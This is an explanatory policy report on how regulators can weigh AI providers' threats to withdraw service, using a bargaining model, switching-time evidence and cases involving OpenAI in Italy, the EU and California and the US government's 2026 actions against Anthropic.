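# Regulating a critical AI provider that threatens to withdraw its service

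## What makes a threat to withdraw service work

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) models over the internet. The company usually keeps the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training and needed to run the model, so users cannot run it themselves if the company cuts off their access. Governments have begun to impose safety rules on these services, and when a regulator enforces one, the provider may threaten to leave rather than comply.

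A threat to withdraw a service has force when hospitals, banks and public offices rely on the service in their daily work and cannot replace it quickly. Enforcing a rule may then hurt the people it protects, and an official who fears this may soften or delay the rule, which benefits the provider even if it never leaves. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company could "cease operating" in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was then a draft. The Next Web's *Tech lords threatening to pull services should stop crying wolf* (2023) took this for a bluff and dared Altman to go ahead, but a regulator needs a more reliable way to judge such a warning.

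### Five events that people call leaving

Withdrawal is a provider's decision to stop serving users in a jurisdiction, wherever the company is based. Users lose a service they already have, and the regulator's conduct might change the provider's decision.

Relocation means moving headquarters, staff or assets. A company can move its head office from one US state to another without interrupting service to customers in the old state. The old state loses jobs and tax revenue, and perhaps some assets that its courts could have reached, but customers there don't have to find a new supplier.

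A provider may also keep its existing service running but withhold a new product. This does harm, but the harm builds slowly as the local version falls behind.

Financial failure is different because the provider does not choose it. Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* recounts how the software company Builder.ai became insolvent in 2025 after a lender took most of its money. If a company in the supply chain defaults, the lenders who financed a data centre can influence whether the service continues, though they are several steps removed from the customer's contract. The prospect of failure can still give a company leverage. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* argues that OpenAI benefits from the impression that the US government could not let it collapse, because that impression makes ending official support look damaging. Leicht doubts that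 the leverage is as strong as it looks, because other firms would find uses for the chips and data centres, and a bailout would be unpopular. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, distinguished needing AI from needing OpenAI. Leicht accepts the distinction in principle but thinks it is hard to act on, since one large collapse could drag down the rest of the industry.

Finally, another government may order a shutdown. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a US export-control directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models for all customers worldwide, while its other models kept running. Fortune (2026) wrote that Europe's dependence on American technology was harder to ignore afterwards.

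A regulator who relaxes a safety rule to keep a service running protects against only some of the ways the service could stop. The concession might keep the provider from withdrawing, relocating or withholding a product, but it does nothing about a foreign order to stop the service and very little about insolvency.

### Dependence and switching time

A dependent user is a person or institution that would suffer serious harm if the service stopped before a replacement was working. Switching time, the time from loss of a service until a tested replacement does the same job, is a better guide to who is dependent than the number of users. In a UK survey announced in October 2026, 86% of financial firms reported using AI, but that figure includes both banks that draft memos with AI and banks that screen payments for fraud with it. If their service stopped, ten million people who use a chatbot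 for recipes and emails could open a rival's chatbot the same evening, while the harm at forty hospitals would grow every day until they had validated a new diagnostic tool.

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) sorts a firm's dependencies on AI by what the firm could do if the AI became unavailable. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model with acceptable effort, degradable if it could return to a manual process or simpler software, and irreducible if it could do neither. A bank's customer-service assistant is degradable as long as the bank keeps a staffed call centre. A model that monitors transactions is irreducible if the bank has scrapped the older software that did the job. A fallback is a second model, an older model or a manual process kept ready in case the main service stops, and Shelby calls it "fictional" when nobody staffs or rehearses it.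 A firm can therefore become more dependent without anyone deciding that it should, for example as its call centre shrinks year by year.

Whether a threat works also depends on the number of suppliers, and the evidence on this is mixed. The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), through which national financial authorities coordinate, warned that generative AI relies on a small number of suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud infrastructure and pre-trained models. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* finds growing competition among the models themselves. The number of developers offering the best performance for a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and developers stay in that group for only a few months. The cloud market is more concentrated, with three companies holding 74% of it worldwide in 2023. The OECD also finds that the overwhelming majority of leading models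 come from the United States or China. If a single American company withdraws, a country can probably turn to another, but this option helps much less if the US government has cut off access.

A customer that finds an equally good model elsewhere still has work to do before it can switch. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system for call-centre staff that handles 5.3 million chats a month across six regions. Its model, Claude 3 Haiku, was approaching retirement. Eleven candidates passed the company's checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. The team then tested them for accuracy, speed, how often they declined to answer, whether they followed the required output format and whether their tone suited business use. Five passed these tests. In two of the regions outside the United States, only one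 of the five was available, and it could not process files, so the team ended up replacing one model with two. Quality was at least as good as before, and the old prompts (the written instructions that steer a model) carried over better than expected, but the team had to run the tests to find this out.

The best evidence on how long such changes take is *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), which traced what open-source projects did when OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model that their code called. An estimated 82% of the moves to another model came after the shutdown date, and the median move came 39 days late. Of the late moves, 9% came within a week of the shutdown and 55% within three months. Long notice helped. With a year's warning, 13% of moves were late, compared with 89% with the 60 to 114 days that Anthropic gave.

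These figures reflect both neglect and difficulty. The median change added 14 lines of code, so much of the delay probably came from not noticing or not hurrying, and only 40% of the late moves repaired something in live use. A national withdrawal would get more attention, but it would also rule out the option most projects took. Roughly seven in ten moved to a newer model from the same provider, and only 8% changed provider. Projects that had trained a customised version of the retired model had to change far more code, adding a median of 693 lines. Projects with software that could route requests to several providers needed smaller changes but did not make them any sooner.

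Price seems to be a minor obstacle. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the cost of continuing a long conversation with one provider against the cost of sending the whole history to a rival. For a history of 100,000 tokens (fragments of words), the rival's first charge was about 25 times the incumbent's. Almost all of that gap came from the incumbent's discount on text it has recently processed and stored. Without the discount, the incumbent would have charged more than the rival. Firms nonetheless rarely swap suppliers. A survey cited in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) found that 11% of enterprise teams had changed model provider in a year, which the paper interprets to mean that firms add providers and seldom drop one. Many large customers may therefore already have a contract with a second supplier, which would save them weeks of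 purchasing, but they would still have to do the testing.

Some users depend on a model in a way that no test can measure. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts protesting against OpenAI's replacement of its GPT-4o model in August 2025. About 13% described work built around the model, and about 27% described an emotional bond with it. For users with such a bond, a rival product does not do "the same job", and there is no obvious limit to how long switching would take. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, concluded from 150 posts that attachment shortens the period in which regulators and providers can still change a system without a backlash. Both studies sampled only people who chose to post, so they show that such attachment exists but are weak evidence of how common it is.

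### A simple model of the bargain

A credible threat is one that the party making it would gain by carrying out, or that others believe it would. Take the provider first. Let π be its profit in the jurisdiction before the rule, C the cost of complying there, S the cost to it if other jurisdictions copied the rule, and X the cost of leaving, such as refunds, broken contracts and lost goodwill. If it stays and complies it earns π − C − S. If it leaves it earns −X. It gains by leaving when

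C + S > π + X.

In an invented example, a provider makes a $100 million profit in a market before complying with a rule. Complying would cost it $30 million and leaving would cost it $20 million, so it would leave only if it expected other markets' copying of the rule to cost it more than $90 million. A threat to leave is therefore most believable from a provider that earns little in a market whose rule larger markets might adopt. The cost of copying, S, counts only to the extent that leaving would stop the copying, which is often doubtful.

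*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a reason to expect threats to withdraw from large markets to fail. It predicted that the size of the EU market would lead firms to build compliant products rather than leave, and that firms would then sometimes sell those products elsewhere to avoid the cost of running two versions. A firm that already sells its compliant product in another country loses little when that country copies the rule. But the paper also notes that if compliance makes a product worse, the firm has more reason to keep a separate version for the rest of the world.

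The regulator has its own sum. Let B be the benefit of the rule if the provider stays and complies, H the harm if it leaves, and p the chance that it leaves. Dropping the rule counts as zero. Standing firm is worth (1 − p)B − pH on average, so the regulator gains by standing firm when (1 − p)B exceeds pH, or in other words when

p < B / (B + H).

An earlier version of this threshold appears in Cold War strategy. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation, asked how likely an American attack would have to look before Soviet leaders preferred to strike first. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) used the term "critical risk" for the probability at which a decision-maker is indifferent between two courses of action. Substituting the regulator's payoffs into his formula gives B/(B + H).

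Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rule is worth $200 million and losing the service does $5 million of harm a day. If the provider withdraws, the total harm is then $5 million times the number of days it takes to switch to a replacement.

| Switching time | Harm of exit (H) | Highest chance of exit the regulator can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $35 million | 85% |
| 30 days | $150 million | 57% |
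| 120 days | $600 million | 25% |
| 365 days | $1,825 million | 10% |

For the same rule, provider and daily harm, a one-in-three chance of exit is enough to make enforcement not worth the risk at 120 days. At 30 days, enforcement is worth the risk even if the regulator thinks exit is slightly more likely than not.

Ninety days' notice could turn the 120-day case into the 30-day case if users spent the notice period switching, but Kim's results suggest that many would not. Real harm also doesn't build up at a constant daily rate. A hospital may cope on paper records for a week and then fail badly, and help that arrives after it can no longer tolerate the disruption may come too late, as Internet Policy Review points out.

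H is also hard to know. An FSB survey of its members found that financial authorities struggle to assess how critical AI services are, because they need to understand in detail how each firm uses them and which providers the whole sector shares. Fewer than half collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. A regulator in this position may mistake a 30-day problem for a 120-day one and give in unnecessarily.

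### What the model leaves out

In the model, p is a fact that the regulator estimates, but in practice the provider tries to influence it. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) describes a threat as a game in which the victim resists or complies, and the threatener then accepts the result or punishes the victim. Most threats are somewhat implausible because punishing also harms the threatener. Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat more believable, each with a corporate equivalent. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably (cancel the local contracts from a fixed date), stake something it would lose by backing down (promise investors in public that it will leave), keep the victim unsure whether punishing would be rational (keep the local accounts opaque), or seem irrational. A bluffing provider will choose whichever step is easiest to reverse, so a regulator can learn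 something from how hard a step would be to undo.

Reputation changes the calculation for both sides. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extortionist with twenty targets who may want one of them to resist, because carrying out that threat keeps the other nineteen in line. A provider that serves a hundred countries could abandon a small one for the same reason. Others also watch how the regulator responds. If giving way invites later threats that would cost $100 million, dropping the rule is worth minus $100 million instead of zero, and the tolerable chance of exit in the 120-day example rises from 25% to 37.5%. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a one-off game between two players leaves out such signals to others. Repeated dealings also restrain the provider, because customers who have tested and moved to an alternative may not return, and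 it cannot make the same threat to them twice.

The model's most serious omission concerns dangers that cross borders. It assumes that the regulator gets no benefit from the rule if the provider leaves, which is too pessimistic for a purely local danger. If a rule protects teenagers from a particular companion chatbot and the chatbot leaves, the teenagers are still safe from it. The tolerable chance of exit then rises to B/H, which is 33% in the 120-day case. In the 30-day case, B exceeds H, so the regulator should always stand firm.

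A provider's withdrawal does not remove the danger of cyberattacks, because an attacker abroad can go on using its model against the country it has left. In May 2026, Shelby reports, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury warned that the most advanced models already exceeded the cyber abilities of a skilled human practitioner. In August the chair of the FSB urged financial firms to prepare for more software vulnerabilities and faster patching, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026). When the provider leaves, the regulator loses any power to inspect it or demand a fix. Local banks may also lose a tool they used for defence. If those losses come to another $100 million, the threshold in the 120-day case falls to 22%. One country acting alone is therefore in its weakest position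 on the dangers that most need a rule. Several countries enforcing the same rule together are in a stronger position, because the provider would have to give up its profit in all of them.

### What a regulator can change

A regulator can reduce the harm of a provider's exit by shortening the time users need to switch. Users can switch faster if they can take their data, settings and workflows to another provider in usable form (portability) and if they have a rehearsed fallback. Another measure is escrow, in which a third party holds what is needed to run the service and releases it when agreed events occur. These measures also help in an insolvency or a foreign shutdown, when there is nobody to bargain with.

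A government can discourage a provider from leaving suddenly by imposing a continuity requirement, which is a legal duty to keep a service running or wind it down in an orderly way for a set period. This gives the provider a reason to stay or leave gradually if it has local assets or wants to do business in the country again, but the duty may be hard to enforce otherwise. Strict exit requirements may also discourage new providers from entering the market, which would leave users with fewer alternatives.

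The regulator has more control over the breadth of its order than over any other factor. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court, while a lawsuit proceeds, to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, and to make it keep minors off ChatGPT and limit the product's human-like features. Scribner (2026), in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*, notes that OpenAI could respond by changing the product nationwide, tailoring it to Florida or stopping some services there. Each demand puts a different part of the service at risk.

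A narrower order usually gives up some safety, so it is worthwhile only if it makes exit sufficiently less likely or less harmful. In the 120-day example, if the full rule is worth $200 million and carries a 20% chance of exit, standing firm is worth $40 million on average. A rule half as valuable is worth $65 million on average with a 5% chance of exit, but its average value is negative with a 15% chance.

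## OpenAI in Italy, the European Union and California, 2023–2025

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI cut off its users in Italy, spoke of leaving the European Union and reportedly discussed moving out of California. Only users in Italy lost service, because a regulator there had issued an order so broad that the company could not obey it and keep ChatGPT running.

### Four weeks without ChatGPT in Italy

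On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that names, email addresses and parts of payment card details might also have been visible. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry, and on 30 March it issued an urgent order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. According to *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023), the Garante found that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data and had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data. It also found that ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms barred children under 13.

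The Garante ordered a temporary "limitation" of all processing of data about people in Italy, effective when OpenAI received the decision. A chatbot cannot answer without processing what its user types, so OpenAI blocked Italian users. Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

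OpenAI asked for a meeting on 3 April, and its managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. In letters on 6 and 7 April, the company offered to cooperate and asked for an end to the halt. On 11 April the Garante set its conditions in a second order, the *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The halt would lapse if OpenAI took seven measures by 30 April. Two more measures had later deadlines. The table compares these demands with what OpenAI told the Garante it had done, as recorded in the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

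| The Garante's demand | Deadline | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a notice explaining how it trains on personal data | 30 April | Published a privacy policy on training |
| Let people object to the use of data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Added a form for objections and deletion requests |
| Let people correct false output about them, or delete the data if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Said it was still researching correction, and took requests by email or form |
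| Show the notice before sign-up, and to existing users when they return | 30 April | Put links on the home, log-in and sign-up pages, and a pop-up window for existing users |
| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Cited "legitimate interest" instead |
| Let users opt out of training | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
| Ask users their age and turn away minors | 30 April | Turned away under-13s, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
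| Submit a plan for real age verification | 31 May, in use by 30 September | Sent a list of options in May and chose a supplier in September |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed in advance | 15 May | Ran newspaper items without prior agreement |

ChatGPT became available in Italy again on 28 April. A spokesman said that OpenAI had "met or clarified" the issues, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023), but OpenAI had not met all of them. It had not built a way to correct false statements about people, and its age gate admitted teenagers who said that a parent had agreed. The Garante welcomed the progress but kept its inquiry open.

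The seven conditions required notices, forms and a date-of-birth field, but did not require OpenAI to retrain or weaken its AI model. In terms of the bargaining model, the cost of complying was therefore small compared with the profit from a national market. Leaving Italy would not have stopped other regulators from copying these demands, because OpenAI had no establishment recognised by European privacy authorities at the time, so every national authority could act against it under the same law (PPC Land, *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*, 2026).

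### The fine and the Rome court

The two later measures, an information campaign and age checks, caused more trouble. On 15 May the newspaper *La Repubblica* published an interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and OpenAI took out space in that paper and in *La Stampa* to explain ChatGPT. Three days later the Garante objected that it had not agreed to the content. OpenAI then proposed messages on national radio and television, but in June the authority replied that the plans fell below its expectations and would probably not reach the intended public. There was more progress on age checks. In September OpenAI said that an outside company, Yoti, would carry them out, using methods that included scanning an identity document and estimating age from a selfie, with an error of 1.79 years.

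On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for the original breaches and for the failed campaign, and ordered a new six-month campaign. OpenAI appealed, and on 18 March 2026 a Rome court annulled the whole decision without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The court based its decision on jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, a company established in one member state answers to that state's authority for cross-border processing. OpenAI had incorporated an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and Ireland's regulator recognised it as the company's European establishment on 15 February 2024. The court held that an open case must pass to the new lead authority if the company gains one before the final decision, so the Garante had lost its power to punish OpenAI almost nine months before it tried to. The Garante had argued that the rule covered only continuing breaches. The judge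 replied that a court would then have to examine the merits of a case just to determine who could hear it.

OpenAI set up the Irish company four days after the data leak and six days before the Italian order, so it was not reacting to the order, though it may have been reacting to the leak. The court made no finding on motive. Having a corporate address in Dublin took the case away from the Italian regulator without any change that users had to notice. The halt had led to changes in the product within a month. The fine came nineteen months after the halt, and OpenAI never had to pay it.

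### What the block did to programmers

Italian programmers lost ChatGPT overnight while programmers in neighbouring countries kept it. Kreitmeir and Raschky, two economists at Monash University, used this difference to estimate what the service was worth to the Italian programmers. The first version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), uses data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, which records the time of every public action. It covers 8,193 users, 1,786 of them in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. Kreitmeir and Raschky measured how activity changed in Italy after the block and subtracted the change in the other two countries, a method called difference-in-differences.

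The study found that users in Italy were about 50% less likely to publish a finished version of a piece of software (a release) over the first two working days, with no significant effect over the next three. The fall appeared only among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. On an average day, only about 24 in every 1,000 of these users published a release, and the estimated effect was a drop of 12. Three broader measures of activity did not change significantly.

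The economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), in which the main result no longer holds. They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared the four working days before the block with the four after it. Overall output did not change significantly, but Italians became less likely to close an "issue", a reported fault or a task on a project's list. The daily chance fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%, with the drop concentrated among experienced users.

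Less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by about two percentage points from 23%, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. The gain peaked two days after the block and then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that these users had been losing time to answers they could not tell were faulty, but concede that ChatGPT may simply have distracted them.

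Many Italians also got around the block. The 2023 paper used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it. On the first working day, a 100-point index of Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, was 52 points above that estimate. Over the week, it averaged 21 points above. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%.

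These leaks limit what a regulator can learn from the study. Anyone with a VPN could evade the block, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working in Italy throughout. The data cover only public code and stop before Easter, less than a week into the four-week block. The authors interpret their results as a lower bound on the effect of losing access.

ChatGPT was also only four months old. Few firms could yet have dismissed staff or scrapped older software because of it, so almost everyone could go back to their old way of working. Switching time was close to zero for most of them, and the Garante could stop the service without doing much harm. A bank whose only fraud screening now runs on a commercial model has no older system to return to, and it cannot run its payments through an employee's VPN. The Italian figures are therefore a poor guide to the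 harm a sudden withdrawal would do today, but they do show that a larger sample and a different measure of output can change even the sign of an early estimate.

### Altman's warning to the European Union

Altman's remark that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU came less than a month after ChatGPT returned to Italy. Perrigo's *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (2023) first reported it in *TIME* on 24 May. Altman said at University College London that day that the company would try to comply with the draft AI Act, but that there were "technical limits to what's possible". According to ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* (2023), the company's concerns included proposals to make developers disclose their use of copyrighted training material and to class systems such as GPT-4 as "high risk", which would bring extra safety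 duties.

Thierry Breton, the European commissioner for the internal market, replied the next day that the rules "cannot be bargained". He also pointed to his idea of a voluntary pact to help companies prepare while lawmakers finished the Act, as Malay Mail (2023) reported. On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave.

Altman's statement, taken literally, was a warning about what OpenAI was able to do rather than a threat to punish the EU for its choice. A regulator can test such a warning by asking which duty is impossible and adjusting only that duty. The Garante had done this in April, when it agreed to accept deletion wherever correction was impossible with existing technology.

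Altman's statement was a weak threat because he had done nothing to make backing down difficult, and he backed down in one tweet. Tech Wire Asia's *OpenAI can't leave, won't leave Europe* also quotes him telling *TIME* that finding a site for a European research and engineering office was "part of the goal of this trip". Ellsberg advised people making threats to make it hard for themselves to back down, but a company that invests in a new office makes it more expensive to leave.

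The draft changed in OpenAI's favour. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament approved a text that dropped earlier wording suggesting general-purpose AI was inherently high risk. The new text instead set a shorter list of duties for developers of "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large quantities of data. Developers would have to assess risks, prevent their models from generating illegal content and disclose whether they had trained on copyrighted work. OpenAI told *TIME* that it had supported the new category, according to an extract in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023).

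The dates make it unlikely that Altman's threat caused this. In a second article that June, Perrigo used documents that *TIME* had obtained under freedom of information rules to show that OpenAI had lobbied officials for weaker rules. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* dates the argument against a "high risk" label to 2022, and OpenAI said that it had commented on the draft in September of that year, eight months before Altman spoke in London. Two parliamentary committees adopted the separate duties for foundation models on 11 May 2023, thirteen days before he spoke.

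Ordinary lobbying is a better explanation, though even that is an inference from OpenAI asking for something and later getting it. Lawmakers had their own reasons to treat a general-purpose model differently from software like job applicant screening tools. Altman's remark could still have influenced the final negotiations between Parliament and the member states, which came later, but nothing in the published record connects it to a particular clause.

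The law the EU adopted in 2024 kept separate duties for general-purpose models, and OpenAI stayed in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint* (2026) describes the company as the first US-based developer to sign the code of practice for such models.

### The restructuring dispute in California

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm to raise money. By 2025 it wanted to reorganise that arm so that investors could hold ordinary shares, and about $19 billion of funding depended on the change. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both had the power to challenge it, because charity law protects assets given for a public purpose. A coalition of foundations, nonprofits and labour unions urged California to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company.

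In September the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that executives had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the plan. SFist, a San Francisco news site, repeated the description of the move as a "last-ditch" option and wrote that a spokesperson denied the company was considering it. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reports a narrower denial, that there were no concrete plans to move. That denial is compatible with the *Journal*'s report, because executives could have discussed a move without making plans.

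The option under discussion was moving OpenAI out of the state, so Californians would have kept ChatGPT. According to the agreement that ended the dispute, OpenAI brings California thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits, which gives an idea of what the state stood to lose.

A move would probably not have freed the company from the review. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and California supervises it because it does business and holds charitable assets in California. Moving the head office to Texas would not by itself have ended either connection, and Delaware's attorney general would have continued a separate review.

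On 27 October 2025 the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding. The attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring, on condition that the information OpenAI had supplied was complete and accurate. In return OpenAI accepted a set of terms, of which these concern safety:

- On safety and security questions, the directors of the new company may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh the financial interests of shareholders.
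- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can demand precautions, up to halting a release, even when a model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The nonprofit must tell the attorney general before it makes any material change to this authority.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's, but may attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
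- OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others.

The last of these is too vague to enforce easily. The others are specific, but they give power to a committee inside OpenAI. The memorandum gives the attorney general no power to halt a release, sets no risk thresholds, and does not require outside testing of models.

The terms on governance mostly protect the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them while it holds a special class of shares, which it may choose to give up. Most of the directors must be independent of management. The company must publish a report on its mission every year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in control of the company, its mission or the rights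 attached to the special shares.

OpenAI's public assurance that it will stay in California is also a term of the memorandum. OpenAI "will maintain" the nonprofit's headquarters in the state and place the company's there too, subject to the nonprofit's freedom to advance its mission and to both boards' duties under Delaware law. It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before relocating either headquarters. He can use that time to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, or go to court in San Francisco, where the parties agreed to settle disputes. He cannot veto a move, and the memorandum sets no penalty for leaving. It also does not oblige OpenAI to keep serving users in California, though nobody had suggested it would stop.

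Outsiders cannot tell whether the talk of leaving won OpenAI easier terms. The company made its main concession, on the nonprofit's control, four months before the *Journal*'s report. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, was among the critics who wanted more. She argued that the profits should go back to the public that the nonprofit was meant to serve, but the memorandum requires no payment to the state or to other charities. The attorney general may have doubted that he could win such a payment in court, or he may have worried about losing the company. The reported talk clearly made staying in California something OpenAI could offer in exchange, where before it had been taken for granted.

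### Could a leading AI company leave the United States?

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argues in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* that threats of this general kind are empty at the national level. To escape the US government's reach, a leading AI company would have to move its chips, staff, money and model weights abroad, and the president could stop it without asking Congress.

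The two most important laws are the Export Administration Regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Under the first, shipping controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if the owner keeps them, and the executive decides which items need a licence. IEEPA lets the president block transactions in which a foreign party has an interest, after declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company moving overseas would almost certainly need to make such a transaction, even just to rent offices or open a bank account.

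Redwood then argues that the company's workarounds would fail. The company could not leave in secret, because it would need to move millions of chips and smugglers move them in batches of a few thousand. It could abandon its American assets and start again elsewhere, but most of the computing power it uses is probably in the United States. Washington could press chip makers to refuse its orders, and any international bank that wants American business would have to turn it away. Redwood also expects the government to be willing to act, since administrations of both parties have treated leadership in AI as a matter of national security.

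The argument is persuasive about a sudden, hostile departure, though its legal side is less certain than its practical side. Redwood's precedents include limits on sales to the Chinese company Huawei and on American investment in foreign chips, but none involves a president stopping an American company from moving abroad. A court would have to accept that the threat came from outside the country even though the company causing alarm was American. Redwood thinks courts would read this requirement broadly. It also argues that a recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs under IEEPA does not undermine its case, because tariffs are taxes, not prohibitions. Events have strengthened Redwood's case that the executive would be willing to act. In June 2026 an export-control directive led Anthropic to disable two models, which showed that the executive will use such powers against a leading American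 AI company.

Redwood concludes that AI companies will not be able to bargain against regulation by threatening to relocate. That holds for a federal rule that the White House supports. If the president dislikes the rule, he may side with the company and decline to use these powers, and no regulator can use them in his place.

The conclusion does not apply to the threats that OpenAI reportedly made. Neither law would cover a move from San Francisco to Austin, which exports nothing and needs no foreign party, so California had to rely on its own charity law and a 21-day notice clause. Leaving a foreign market is even easier. OpenAI left Italy by blocking connections from that country, without moving chips, staff or money across a border, and it could have done the same in the other 26 EU members without a US licence.

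## The US government's actions against Anthropic in 2026

The US government twice restricted access to Anthropic's AI models in 2026. In February it told federal agencies to stop using Claude, the company's main family of models, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use. In June it ordered the company to block foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone.

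Anthropic did not threaten to withdraw its service in either dispute, but the Pentagon treated a possible cutoff by the company as a military risk and considered forcing Anthropic to supply it. In June, users around the world lost access to a service in a single evening.

### The dispute over military use

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to replace all its usage limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most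 of the limits but kept the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that lawmakers had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what surveillance could do. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), replied that no supplier would hold a veto over the military. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that commanders face uncertainty when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful uses of it.

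Anthropic had little practical control because it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and could not technically enforce the two limits, which existed only in the contract. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which is nearly the opposite of threatening to withdraw.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The first option treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. The California court later held this contradiction against the government.

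### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Its main power lets the president require a company to accept an order that he considers necessary for national defence, and to fill it ahead of other customers' orders. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. Congress has since widened "national defence" to include protecting critical infrastructure. In January 2001 Bill Clinton and then George W. Bush used the Act to make gas suppliers keep selling to a Californian utility, even though the suppliers feared it could not pay.

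The Act gives the government a strong case for demanding continued access to a model that Anthropic already sells. If computing power ran short, the government could also require Anthropic to serve the Pentagon before commercial customers, and the Act would protect the company from those customers' claims for damages. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The prison term would be the main deterrent, because executives could face it and the fine is too small to matter to Anthropic.

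It is much less clear that the government could use the Act to remove Anthropic's usage limits. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is such a term. The government could answer that the policy was negotiable, since Anthropic had already relaxed it for the Pentagon. It could also argue that the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Hegseth did not use the Act, so no court had to decide between these arguments.

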